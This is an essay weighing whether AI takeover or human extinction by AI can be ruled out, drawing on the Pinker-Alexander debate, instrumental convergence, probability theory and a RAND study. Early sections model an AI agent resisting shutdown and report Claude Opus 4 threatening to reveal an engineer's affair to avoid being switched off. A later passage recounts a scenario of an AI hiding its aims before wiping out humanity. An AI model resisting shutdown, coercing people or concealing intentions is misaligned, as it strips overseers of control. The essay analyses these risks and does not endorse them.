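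According to IT之家, Pinker similarly thinks that scenarios such as the "paperclip maximiser" confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance. The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up everything, including people, as raw material. But its inventors meant it as an example of a machine with no desire for dominance. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that those who worry about AI have long used it to argue that a machine could kill people without malice.

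Their argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many different goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an early version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and stops people from changing its goal. Almost any task therefore gives it a reason to preserve itself, even without a survival instinct.

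The reasoning about shutdown fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that the system reaches its goal if it keeps running, and *q* the chance if people switch it off. Let *c* be the amount by which resisting lowers its chances, for example because people might catch it and shut it down for good. A system that always picks the action most likely to achieve its goal will resist when

*p* − *c* > *q*

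Suppose an AI agent has to finish a sales forecast by Friday. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it is left on and no chance if someone turns it off. Resisting shutdown would lower its chance to 80%, but that is still better than zero, so it resists. The same calculation would apply to other goals.

The same formula also shows where the claim is weak. It describes a system that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences, understands its own situation and has some way to resist. Engineers could try to build a system that gives weight to obeying a shutdown order, and if they succeeded, it would comply. The case for seizing resources is even weaker when the goal is modest. Control of the world's power stations might raise the chance of finishing the forecast from 90% to 91%, but trying to take them over would probably get the agent shut down. A takeover makes sense only for a system whose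 goal has no natural end, or one powerful enough to attempt it with little risk. Zador and LeCun are right that people choose what to train a system for, so the main question is whether they can reliably give it the goals they intend.

There is some evidence that they can't always do so. Zuhair describes a case in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Huang said the model had probably learned this from a text, perhaps a novel. He may be right, in which case the threat is poor evidence that the model worked out for itself that it should avoid being shut down. But his explanation, which is close to Mitchell's point about stories of rogue AI, also weakens the argument from natural selection. The people who wrote those stories evolved a will to survive, and a model can pick it up from the stories without having evolved.

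It may also matter whether such a system really wants anything. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is a matter of definition. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what people should predict. It hardly affects predictions in chess, where anyone can predict that Stockfish will protect its king. Outside a game, no rules define what counts as winning, and a system without aims of its own might stop when its instructions ran out. But a system that people have given a long task already has an aim to pursue.

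### Intelligence as a single quantity

Pinker's other main objection is that the scenarios treat intelligence as a substance that a machine could have in ever larger amounts. In the passage Alexander quotes from the open letter, Pinker complains that they place animals, dull people, clever people and AI on one scale, with an all-knowing superintelligence at the top. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. In his view, it is also limited by what it knows about the world and can learn more only by observation and experiment.

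In a more dismissive essay in the online magazine Persuasion, a software industry veteran compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, which people judge but cannot measure. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed separate logical, linguistic, spatial, musical and interpersonal intelligences. He also says that an AI system that passes the bar exam has mostly shown that it can recall the law, and that lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions.

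In his reply to the open letter, Alexander argues that the scenarios need no theory of intelligence. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and will eventually pass humans. He also thinks the evidence favours a common scale of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He reports that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found a single factor that explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores, on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

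He illustrates the point with a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. A snake, for example, may be very long but only a few inches high. But a word like "larger" can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones, such as a cruise ship compared with a person.

This defeats the claim that comparing machines with people is meaningless, but it doesn't show that machines will be ahead in everything a takeover requires. Robbins (2026) raises this objection in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, with the question "Smarter at what?" A common factor means that models which do well on some tests tend to do well on others. It doesn't show how high the scale goes, or how a model would perform at something no benchmark measures, such as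 running a secret campaign for years. A brilliant stylist can do well in a writing contest despite weak arithmetic, but a conspirator who plans superbly and keeps secrets badly will probably fail.

Alexander accepts that today's AI systems are better than people at many things and worse at others. He replies that if they keep improving, they will eventually be better than people even at the things they are relatively bad at. He also accepts that improvement will level off one day, but sees no good argument that it will do so just below the human level. The reply is fair, but since he doesn't know where improvement will level off, he also can't be sure that it will do so above the human level in every skill that matters.

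Alexander and Pinker's record on language models gives Alexander some support. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), Aaronson recalled that he and Alexander were more impressed by the abilities of the language model GPT-3, while Pinker was more impressed by its blunders. GPT-3 could fail to work out that one trophy plus two trophies makes three. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such errors, and they did. He now adds that an unreleased OpenAI model has solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to IT之家, Pinker concedes in his open letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become. That mistake weakens his authority on the pace of progress, but it doesn't affect his point about observation and experiment.

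That point is the stronger half of his argument. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight of trials. A machine that did all the thinking in an instant would still need eight years, so the work would go only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if a fraction *f* of the time goes to thinking, instant thought can speed up the whole project by at most

1 / (1 − *f*)

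The limit is severe in medicine, where researchers must wait for cells and patients to respond. It is much looser in mathematics, which needs no laboratory, and in programming, where a test may take seconds. A machine could also run many experiments at once or find overlooked results in published work. Slow experiments would seriously hinder a takeover that needed an untested weapon, but a takeover might require little new science, because people already know how to break into computers, move money and deceive one another. Whether research also yields less as it goes on is a separate question, which matters most for an intelligence explosion.

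### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith rule the scenarios out. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and mathematics cannot model such systems well enough for a computer to reproduce what they do. They conclude that no computer will match human intelligence, let alone surpass it and take over.

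A complex system, in their sense, is harder to predict than a complicated machine such as a jet engine. The system's parts influence one another, and both the parts and their interactions change over time, so data about its past may be a poor guide to its future. A society is one example, because people invent new institutions and change their behaviour when someone predicts it.

Even when the rules stay fixed, prediction can run into a wall. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every *d* days, starts at size *e* and makes the forecast useless at size *E*, the forecast remains useful for

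*T* = *d* × log₂(*E* / *e*)

If a forecast's error doubles every *d* days, halving the starting error extends the forecast by only *d* days. Extending it by ten doubling periods would require measurements about a thousand times as precise. More intelligence helps very little here, because the forecaster lacks data that nobody can collect.

The step from these limits to "no machine can match human intelligence" is the weakest part of the case. It assumes that a machine must model the brain to do what the brain does. Engineers build aircraft without modelling birds. They built chatbots by training them on vast amounts of text, without first writing a mathematical model of conversation. In an earlier paper, Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines could not master human dialogue "in its full generality", even through machine learning. They can still say that chatbots fall short of full generality,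 but chatbots already do much of what a reader of that argument would have expected them to fail at.

A machine also doesn't need to predict everything to outcompete people. Humans drove many species to extinction without being able to model an ecosystem. Governments rule societies they understand poorly, mostly by watching what happens and correcting course. A chess program can't calculate the whole game, but it can win by calculating a little further ahead than its opponent. If nobody can forecast a society for more than a few weeks, the advantage goes to whoever acts faster and corrects mistakes sooner, and that might well be a machine.

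Still, unpredictability is a problem for anyone planning a secret revolt. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, includes an ending in which a superintelligent AI hides its intentions until its makers appear to have solved the problem of controlling it. It then spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before killing nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his rejoinder to Alexander, with this passage. A government that misjudges its citizens can usually try another policy, but a machine that misjudged them before it was secure might lose its only chance, because its operators would then know its intentions. The chaos that Landgrebe and Smith describe makes such a long plan less likely to work, though it also makes it harder for people to be sure that their own safeguards will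 hold.

### Impossible or only less likely

A takeover by a system that sets out to gain control requires that someone builds a capable enough system, that it tries, and that it succeeds. The chance of all this is

P(takeover) = P(capable) × P(tries, if capable) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose a forecaster puts these chances at 60%, 30% and 40%, which gives 7.2%. Zador and LeCun's argument applies to the chance that a capable system tries. If she accepts it and lowers that chance from 30% to 5%, her estimate falls to 1.2%. To reach zero, she would have to believe that no capable system will ever try. Their argument doesn't support that belief, because it shows only that intelligence alone does not create a drive for power. A badly chosen goal, a habit learned from text or an order from an ambitious person might still create one. Zador and LeCun claim more than their argument supports.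 They call an unwitting takeover "unlikely", but they also write that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world, and that robots will stay under human command even in the worst case.

The number of systems matters too. If each of 1,000 independent systems had a one in a thousand chance of seeking control, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real systems are far from independent, because companies run many copies of the same model. A single machine that rebelled might also face 999 obedient ones helping people to stop it, which would lower its chance of success. Even so, the calculation makes it less reassuring that most machines would have no wish to rebel.

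Pinker's argument about knowledge and experiment is a reason for the forecaster to lower her estimates of the chance that a system becomes capable enough and the chance that its attempt succeeds. Halving both would cut her original 7.2% to 1.8%. She would also have to push her dates back, since slow experiments would delay a capable system without preventing it. His argument about the single scale gives her less reason to change her forecast. If it is sound, "smarter than humans" is a poor description of what to fear, but a machine with the particular skills a takeover requires would be just as dangerous.

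Only Landgrebe and Smith's argument would establish an impossibility, and it would be narrower than the one in their title. Even if no machine can fully match human intelligence, one might still take over with a smaller set of skills. The argument also doesn't cover a gradual handover of economies and armies to AI, which wouldn't require a machine to outwit anyone. How much the argument should lower a forecast also depends on how much the forecaster trusts it. A forecaster who would otherwise put the chance of a takeover at 7.2%, and is 90% sure that the argument is sound and covers every route to one, should still put the chance at about 0.7%.

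Whether 0.7% is low enough to ignore depends on the stakes and the resources that precautions require. The 2018 reply to Pinker accepts that the probability is small but argues for "at least some amount of resources, even if modest". The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. In Robbins' reading of the exchange, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

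## Why most experts will not say never

Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, told Fortune in August 2026 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is "not zero" and that saying anything more would be guessing. In 2023 she signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*), and she still thinks it would be irresponsible not to discuss that risk. In the same interview, she also would not accept Elon Musk's forecast that money won't matter in 2036, because she doubts that anyone can predict what the future will look like. She distrusts confident forecasts in both directions, so her "not zero" is probably not a hint at a high number.

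The AI Impacts surveys suggest that most AI researchers decline to rule out the Singularity or an AI takeover. They have several reasons, some of which concern belief in general and would apply equally to claims about asteroids or ghosts.

### Cromwell's rule

In 1650 Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The statistician Dennis Lindley gave Cromwell's name to the rule that nobody should assign a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone does not settle. Lindley's example was the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. He wrote that a sensible person gives it perhaps one chance in a million, because if she gave it none, even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change her mind.

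The reason lies in Bayes' rule, which multiplies a person's prior odds by the likelihood ratio of what she observes. Take a woman who gives an AI takeover one chance in a million, or odds of 1 to 999,999. She then makes three independent observations, each 100 times as probable if a takeover is coming as if it is not. Her new odds are

(1 / 999,999) × 100 × 100 × 100 ≈ 1

or about even. Her neighbour started from zero and saw the same three things. His odds are 0 × 100 × 100 × 100, which is still zero, and a thousand more observations would leave him where he began.

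Three news reports of one incident would not be independent, and would leave her near one in 10,000.

Few people who say "zero" would stick to it whatever the evidence. Jensen Huang put the chance that the world ends by 2030 at 0%, but he would presumably reconsider if machines seized a country's power grid next year. If so, his 0% was a very small number rounded down, and Cromwell's rule is an objection only to a zero that no evidence could change.

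Philosophers disagree about whether the rule is correct. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek examines a principle they call *regularity*: if something is possible, its probability is greater than zero. He counts David Lewis and Rudolf Carnap among its many advocates, but he rejects it. His main counterexample is a dart thrown at random at the number line from 0 to 1. Every point is equally likely to be hit. If each had a chance of one in a million, two million of them would have a combined chance of 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Any other positive number leads to the same problem. Each point must therefore have probability zero, yet the dart hits one of them.

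Lewis answered by allowing infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive number. Hájek calls what followed an arms race, in which defenders of regularity add new numbers and their opponents reply with a larger set of possibilities, such as the points a dart could hit on a line that includes the infinitesimals. He cites a proof by Alexander Pruss that the opponents can always win within anything like the standard theory of probability. Hofweber (2018), in *Cardinality Arguments*, maintains that arguments of this type are mistaken. The dispute was still going when Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, showed that four claims in this area, each somewhat plausible, can't all be true.

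Lewis shared Lindley's worry that a person who initially gives a claim probability zero will stubbornly refuse to believe it no matter what she learns. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, replies that she can raise that probability, provided the evidence itself had probability zero beforehand. If she learns that the dart hit either ½ or ⅓, she can reasonably give each point 50%, although she previously gave both probability zero. He argues that if nobody could ever obtain such evidence, her refusal is not stubborn.

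None of this justifies assigning AI takeover a probability of zero. A takeover could happen in countless ways, so it resembles the dart landing within some stretch of the line, and even a very short stretch has a positive probability. The evidence for a takeover would also be ordinary, such as a machine that operators tried to switch off and couldn't. Everyone gives events like that some chance in advance, so the neighbour can't use Easwaran's method of raising a probability from zero. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, also concedes that the most discussed cases, such as infinite runs of coin tosses, do not come up in scientific practice, though he thinks some others do.

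A better way to defend a probability of zero is to deny that the event is possible. The version of regularity that Hájek finds most plausible requires a nonzero probability only for what is a live possibility for the person concerned, roughly whatever she is not certain is false. Landgrebe and Smith think mathematics rules out a machine equal to human intelligence. They could say that a takeover by such a machine is no more a live possibility for them than the discovery of a largest prime number, and Lindley's exemption for logical truths would seem to cover them, but they would have to be certain of their own proof.

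### When the argument itself may be wrong

A reader opens a scientific report and finds that some catastrophe has a chance of one in a billion. What should she believe? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer that she should believe something higher, because the report's authors may have made a mistake. Their figure holds only if their argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", her overall credence should be

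P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In the example Ord and colleagues give, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance if it is. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The answer depends heavily on how bad things might be if the argument fails. Raising that chance to one in a hundred gives

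P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is one in 100,000, or ten thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the scientists refined their calculation and announced one in a trillion, the reader would have almost no reason to feel safer.

An error rate of one in a thousand is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though a wrong dose can kill. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left one of the reactions out of their model.

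Their main test case was particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up near New York, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps, and if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument was about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. Part of the case for safety was that the Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and got a lower figure, under one in a trillion, so the mistake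 was harmless, but the people who approved the collider had no way of knowing that.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for danger from the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. No chain of human reasoning is nearly that reliable. Mangano's published analysis with Steven Giddings gave no such number, and Ord and colleagues think it was stronger for using three lines of defence, all of which must fail for the danger to be real. First, black holes from the collider should evaporate at once. Second, any that did not evaporate should keep their electric charge, which a dangerous one would have to lose. Third, if they could lose it, similar black holes made by cosmic rays should have destroyed certain dense stars long ago, but astronomers can still see those stars.

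Nobody has a calculation of this sort for AI. The arguments for dismissing a takeover are informal, for example that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, or that science has to wait for slow experiments. Informal arguments are wrong far more often than one time in a thousand. Someone who gives each of these two an 80% chance of being right, and thinks they would fail independently, should put the chance that both are wrong at 4%. The chance is higher if both rest on a shared assumption, such as that people will go on setting the goals and running the laboratories. Even if both arguments are wrong, a takeover does not necessarily follow.

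The correction pulls extreme estimates towards the middle from both ends, so it also counts against near certainty of doom. A pessimist who is only 70% sure of an argument that puts the risk at 99%, and who would otherwise say 10%, should say about 72%. The correction does little to an estimate that already allows for error. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by AI, for example, presumably included their doubts, so adding a further margin for error would count those doubts twice.

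Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails is the hardest quantity to estimate. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reader should have taken the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, her own estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

### Rutherford's moonshine and Simon's twenty years

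Many people who refuse to say never have in mind the story of the nuclear chain reaction. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", according to the next day's report in The Times, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). Leo Szilard, a physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London. In *England 1933*, a typescript of his memories, he recalls thinking about it at a red light. As the light turned green, it occurred to him that neutrons might split some element that released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, and that enough of that element in one place would sustain a chain reaction. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September 1933 and the first working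 chain reaction to 2 December 1942, a little over nine years later.

Rutherford did not exactly say never, although the story usually makes it sound that way. His biographer quotes him as believing that "we are not likely ever to be able to" control atomic energy for any commercial use. The version in Badash (1986) is limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge. Rutherford was discussing beams of protons, and Backreaction agrees that they are a hopeless way to produce power. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report of his talk in the journal Nature, contains the phrase "the merest moonshine", but also a prediction that the neutron will prove "a very powerful weapon of research".

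Rutherford may not have meant it when he dismissed the prospect of releasing the atom's energy. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared someone would do so before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. The historian John Jenkin, whose paper Backreaction summarises, thinks he played the prospect down on purpose. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not Rutherford's real forecast and can't be used to test expert forecasting. It would instead show that what experts say in public may differ from what they expect.

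The narrower lesson is that Rutherford was right about the method he knew but could not assess methods nobody had thought of yet. Anyone who has examined today's AI systems and found them incapable of a takeover is in the same position. Szilard's colleagues also judged his idea by what they could already see. The physicists he told were unenthusiastic, and Patrick Blackett said Szilard would have no luck in England with "such fantastic ideas". Szilard's own first candidate, beryllium, did not work. He had chosen it partly because the published mass of helium was wrong.

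The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected cases like this in a 1962 essay, which a website reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). In one, the astronomer Simon Newcomb "proved" that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Clarke drew from these cases the law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong.

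Clarke's law is no guide to how often experts are wrong, because Clarke went looking for their failures. Nobody collects the cases where they were right, such as when scientists told inventors that their perpetual motion machines would not run. The true numbers are unknown, but if experts had called 1,000 things impossible and 20 of them later happened, a writer could fill a book with the 20 even though the experts were right 98% of the time. Isaac Asimov offered a corollary in the other direction, that when the public rallies with great fervour to an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

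AI researchers have also made wrong forecasts, mostly by promising too much. In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took nearly four decades before a computer, Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were nowhere near it.

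These men were wrong about dates, whereas Newcomb was wrong about whether the thing could happen at all. Comparing the two mistakes is unfair to people who say "never", because their prediction can be proved wrong on any day and "some day" can't. People who say "some day" will therefore have the better record even if they know nothing. A forecast has to include a date to be useful, and the enthusiasts have done badly on dates.

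Szilard had read *The World Set Free*, a novel H. G. Wells wrote in 1913, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. The United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities in 1945, but the general destruction Wells described has not happened so far. A technology can turn out to be possible, and as dangerous as predicted, without causing the catastrophe people expected. Rutherford's mistake, if he made one, is therefore a reason to keep an open mind about very capable machines, but a much weaker reason to expect them to take control.

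### No known law in the way

Physicists can say "never" to perpetual motion because it would break the law of conservation of energy, but no known law of physics rules out a machine more capable than a person. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so that much matter, suitably arranged, can do everything people do. The brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on food a primate could gather, but engineers can use as much material and electricity as they can pay for. Signals in an optical fibre also travel more than a million times as fast as those in a nerve.

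The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Most AI researchers reject this. Even if he is right, the limit applies only to computers, and someone might one day build a different kind of machine that uses the same processes as the brain. Landgrebe and Smith's objection doesn't rule out such a machine either, because it concerns what people can model, not what physics forbids.

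Still, physical possibility is a low standard. Physics also permits a city of a million people on Mars, which may never exist. The brain shows only that physics doesn't rule out a capable enough system the way it rules out perpetual motion. It doesn't show what such a system would do, and physics also permits very capable machines that people keep under control permanently.

### From one in a billion to one in three

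All these reasons lead to "not zero" and stop there. The phrase is true of a chance of one in a billion and also of a chance of one in three. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so for an event that kills everyone the expected deaths are

8.3 billion × 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 8

8.3 billion × 1/3 ≈ 2.8 billion

Expected deaths are an average over the possible outcomes. This event would kill either everyone or no one, so there is no single future in which it kills 2.8 billion people. But the average is a fair guide to how much effort a risk deserves, and here the two figures differ by a factor of more than 300 million. Someone who says only that the risk is "not zero" has not told a government whether to spend its time on other problems, as the first figure suggests, or to treat this one as at least as urgent as any other, as the second does.

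The philosopher Huw Price thinks experts can say something useful without settling how probable an AI disaster is. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he proposes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people may ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in which Nature's editors told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harms AI was already doing. Price thinks they overlooked something other institutions take for granted, which is that one kind of mistake can be worse than another. An emergency room accepts many false alarms so as to miss as few heart attacks as possible. A criminal court instead puts the burden of proof on the prosecution, because it regards convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. Price concludes that the burden of proof lies on those who want to set the risk from AI aside.

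He suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the species. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 38,000 times as high. The comparison is loose, because the aviation figure is per flight and there are about 100,000 flights a day, while the superforecasters were estimating the chance of a single event over most of a century. But even if the right limit were a thousand times more lenient, their estimate would still be about 38 times as high.

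A burden of proof is a rule for making decisions, though, so Price's principle should not raise anyone's estimate of the risk. A juror can think a defendant is probably guilty and still vote to acquit. Similarly, a government could require AI companies to demonstrate safety even if it considered a catastrophe very unlikely.

How likely a disaster must be before we act also depends on the action. Emergency doctors tolerate false alarms because the usual response is a quick test. If the response were open-heart surgery, they would want more evidence first. For AI, research and inspections are like the quick test, and a small chance of disaster is enough to justify them. Halting development would be closer to surgery, since it would delay whatever medicines and other benefits AI might bring. People who all put the chance of disaster at 1% can therefore reasonably disagree about a ban.

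### Pascal's mugging

Someone can exploit a person who takes tiny chances of enormous harm seriously. Suppose a stranger stops a man in the street and asks for ten dollars. He has no weapon, but he says he will otherwise use magical powers to kill a quadrillion people in another universe. The man thinks there is at most one chance in a trillion that this is true. At one in a trillion, the expected death toll from refusing is a quadrillion divided by a trillion, or a thousand people. If the man hesitates, the stranger can name a larger number. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's wager that a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

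Nearly everyone agrees that the man should keep his money, but they disagree about why. One reply is that he should believe the threat less as it grows, because anyone can invent a larger number but very few people could carry out a larger threat. Another is that he should ignore any chance below some threshold, but nobody has a principled way to choose the threshold, and many chances below it can add up to a large one. Ord and colleagues faced the same problem in the objection that, by their reasoning, nobody could safely drop a pencil. They answer that no plausible mechanism leads from dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel.

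Price considers the objection reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that people give in that debate are "very far from tiny". The survey medians of 5% and 10% support him, at least about what researchers say. Unlike the pencil example, AI risk also has a mechanism that people can describe and partly test. Slowing AI down might lead to deaths in a pandemic that better AI would have prevented, but that risk cancels the risk of not slowing down only partly at best, since there is no reason to expect the two to match exactly.

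His answer won't satisfy a reader who distrusts the surveys and puts the chance at one in a billion. If she counts only people alive today, the expected loss is eight deaths, which would justify only a modest effort. The mugger's argument becomes a problem when someone adds future generations. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance becomes an expected loss of ten million lives, and almost any precaution seems worthwhile. That figure rests mostly on a guess about how many people might one day live, so she can fairly ask for a better argument before acting on it. At 10%, the expected deaths among the living come to 830 million, so the case doesn't depend on future generations.

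### What listeners hear in "possible"

When experts express odds in words, listeners supply their own numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, later told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

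Physicists had the same trouble with Szilard's chain reaction. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* describes how Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about it. Fermi answered "Nuts!", by which he meant that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what "remote possibility" meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi did not consider 10% remote, though the two men may have agreed completely about the physics.

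Later experiments found regular patterns in these misunderstandings. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave volunteers sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 10%. Readers tended to place the phrase well above that, toward the middle of the scale, and many did so even when they had the official definitions in front of them. If people read statements about AI the same way, then when an expert calls a takeover "very unlikely" and means one in a thousand, some of her audience will think she means one in five.

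The wording of an uncertain claim also affects what listeners focus on. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that people were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment when they heard there was "some possibility" it would help than when they heard its effect was "quite uncertain", although they took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. The first phrase draws attention to the treatment working and the second to its failing. In other experiments, Teigen and Petra Filkuková found that speakers use "can" for the most extreme outcome they think might occur, while listeners take the same sentence to describe something fairly likely. Someone who says "AI can kill everyone" may therefore be describing a worst case that listeners take to be fairly likely.

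"Not zero" and "cannot be ruled out" probably make readers think about the outcome happening, as "some possibility" does. People rarely mention that a negligible risk is not zero. A pilot who announced that the chance of a crash was not zero would alarm passengers who already knew that. So when an expert says this about AI, the audience assumes she has a particular reason, even if she was only answering a reporter's question. Fortune's headline uses the strong verb "warn" for Ibrahim's statement that the odds are not zero, though Ibrahim declined to guess them.

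The phrase "cannot rule out" can also falsely reassure, because a listener who already thinks the idea absurd will hear a polite no. When researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote that they could not rule out human extinction by AI, they were reporting how far their analysis had got. Readers have to look at the analysis to learn whether the researchers had found an easy route to extinction or had merely failed to rule out a very difficult one.

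## The case that extinction by AI is possible but very hard

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined what an AI system would have to do to kill every human being and what would get in its way. They did not estimate a probability. They found no easy route to human extinction, but they could not rule out two very difficult ones.

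### A search for a counterexample

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed a project on whether AI could cause human extinction, although he considered pandemics and nuclear war more real concerns. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes a team of three sceptics (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) who doubted that percentage forecasts of extinction were much use to policymakers. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered to be wiped out. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

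The team counted a disaster only if it left nobody alive, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough. They also asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. The results are therefore relevant to both of the broad paths to catastrophe that Axios describes, in which people use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. But a forecaster who uses the results still has to estimate the chance that a person or an AI makes the attempt.

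One convincing scenario would refute a hypothesis of this kind, but the word "conclusively" makes the standard of proof high. A scenario with a 30% chance of causing extinction would alarm any government without refuting the hypothesis.

### Why killing almost everyone is not enough

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the human population. The 2022 forecasting tournament set a similar threshold for extinction, at 5,000 people. With 8.3 billion people alive, a disaster would have to kill about 99.99994% of them to cross it. A disease that killed 99.99% would leave 830,000 survivors, 166 times the threshold.

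The team concluded that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched all of them, there would be too few to target everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

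The comparison with the dinosaurs is weaker than it looks. The ancestors of today's birds and mammals survived the impact, so it doesn't show how much ash humans could survive. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. People would probably survive something milder than the worst of these, but nobody knows how much milder it would have to be.

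The team did consider disease a plausible extinction threat. Natural plagues never came close to killing everyone, but Vermeer and his colleagues judged that engineered ones might kill nearly everyone they reached, and that AI might help them spread quickly. The main obstacle is that people would hide. Suppose 500 communities cut themselves off, and each has only a 1% chance of escaping. If their fates are independent, the chance that none escapes is

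0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

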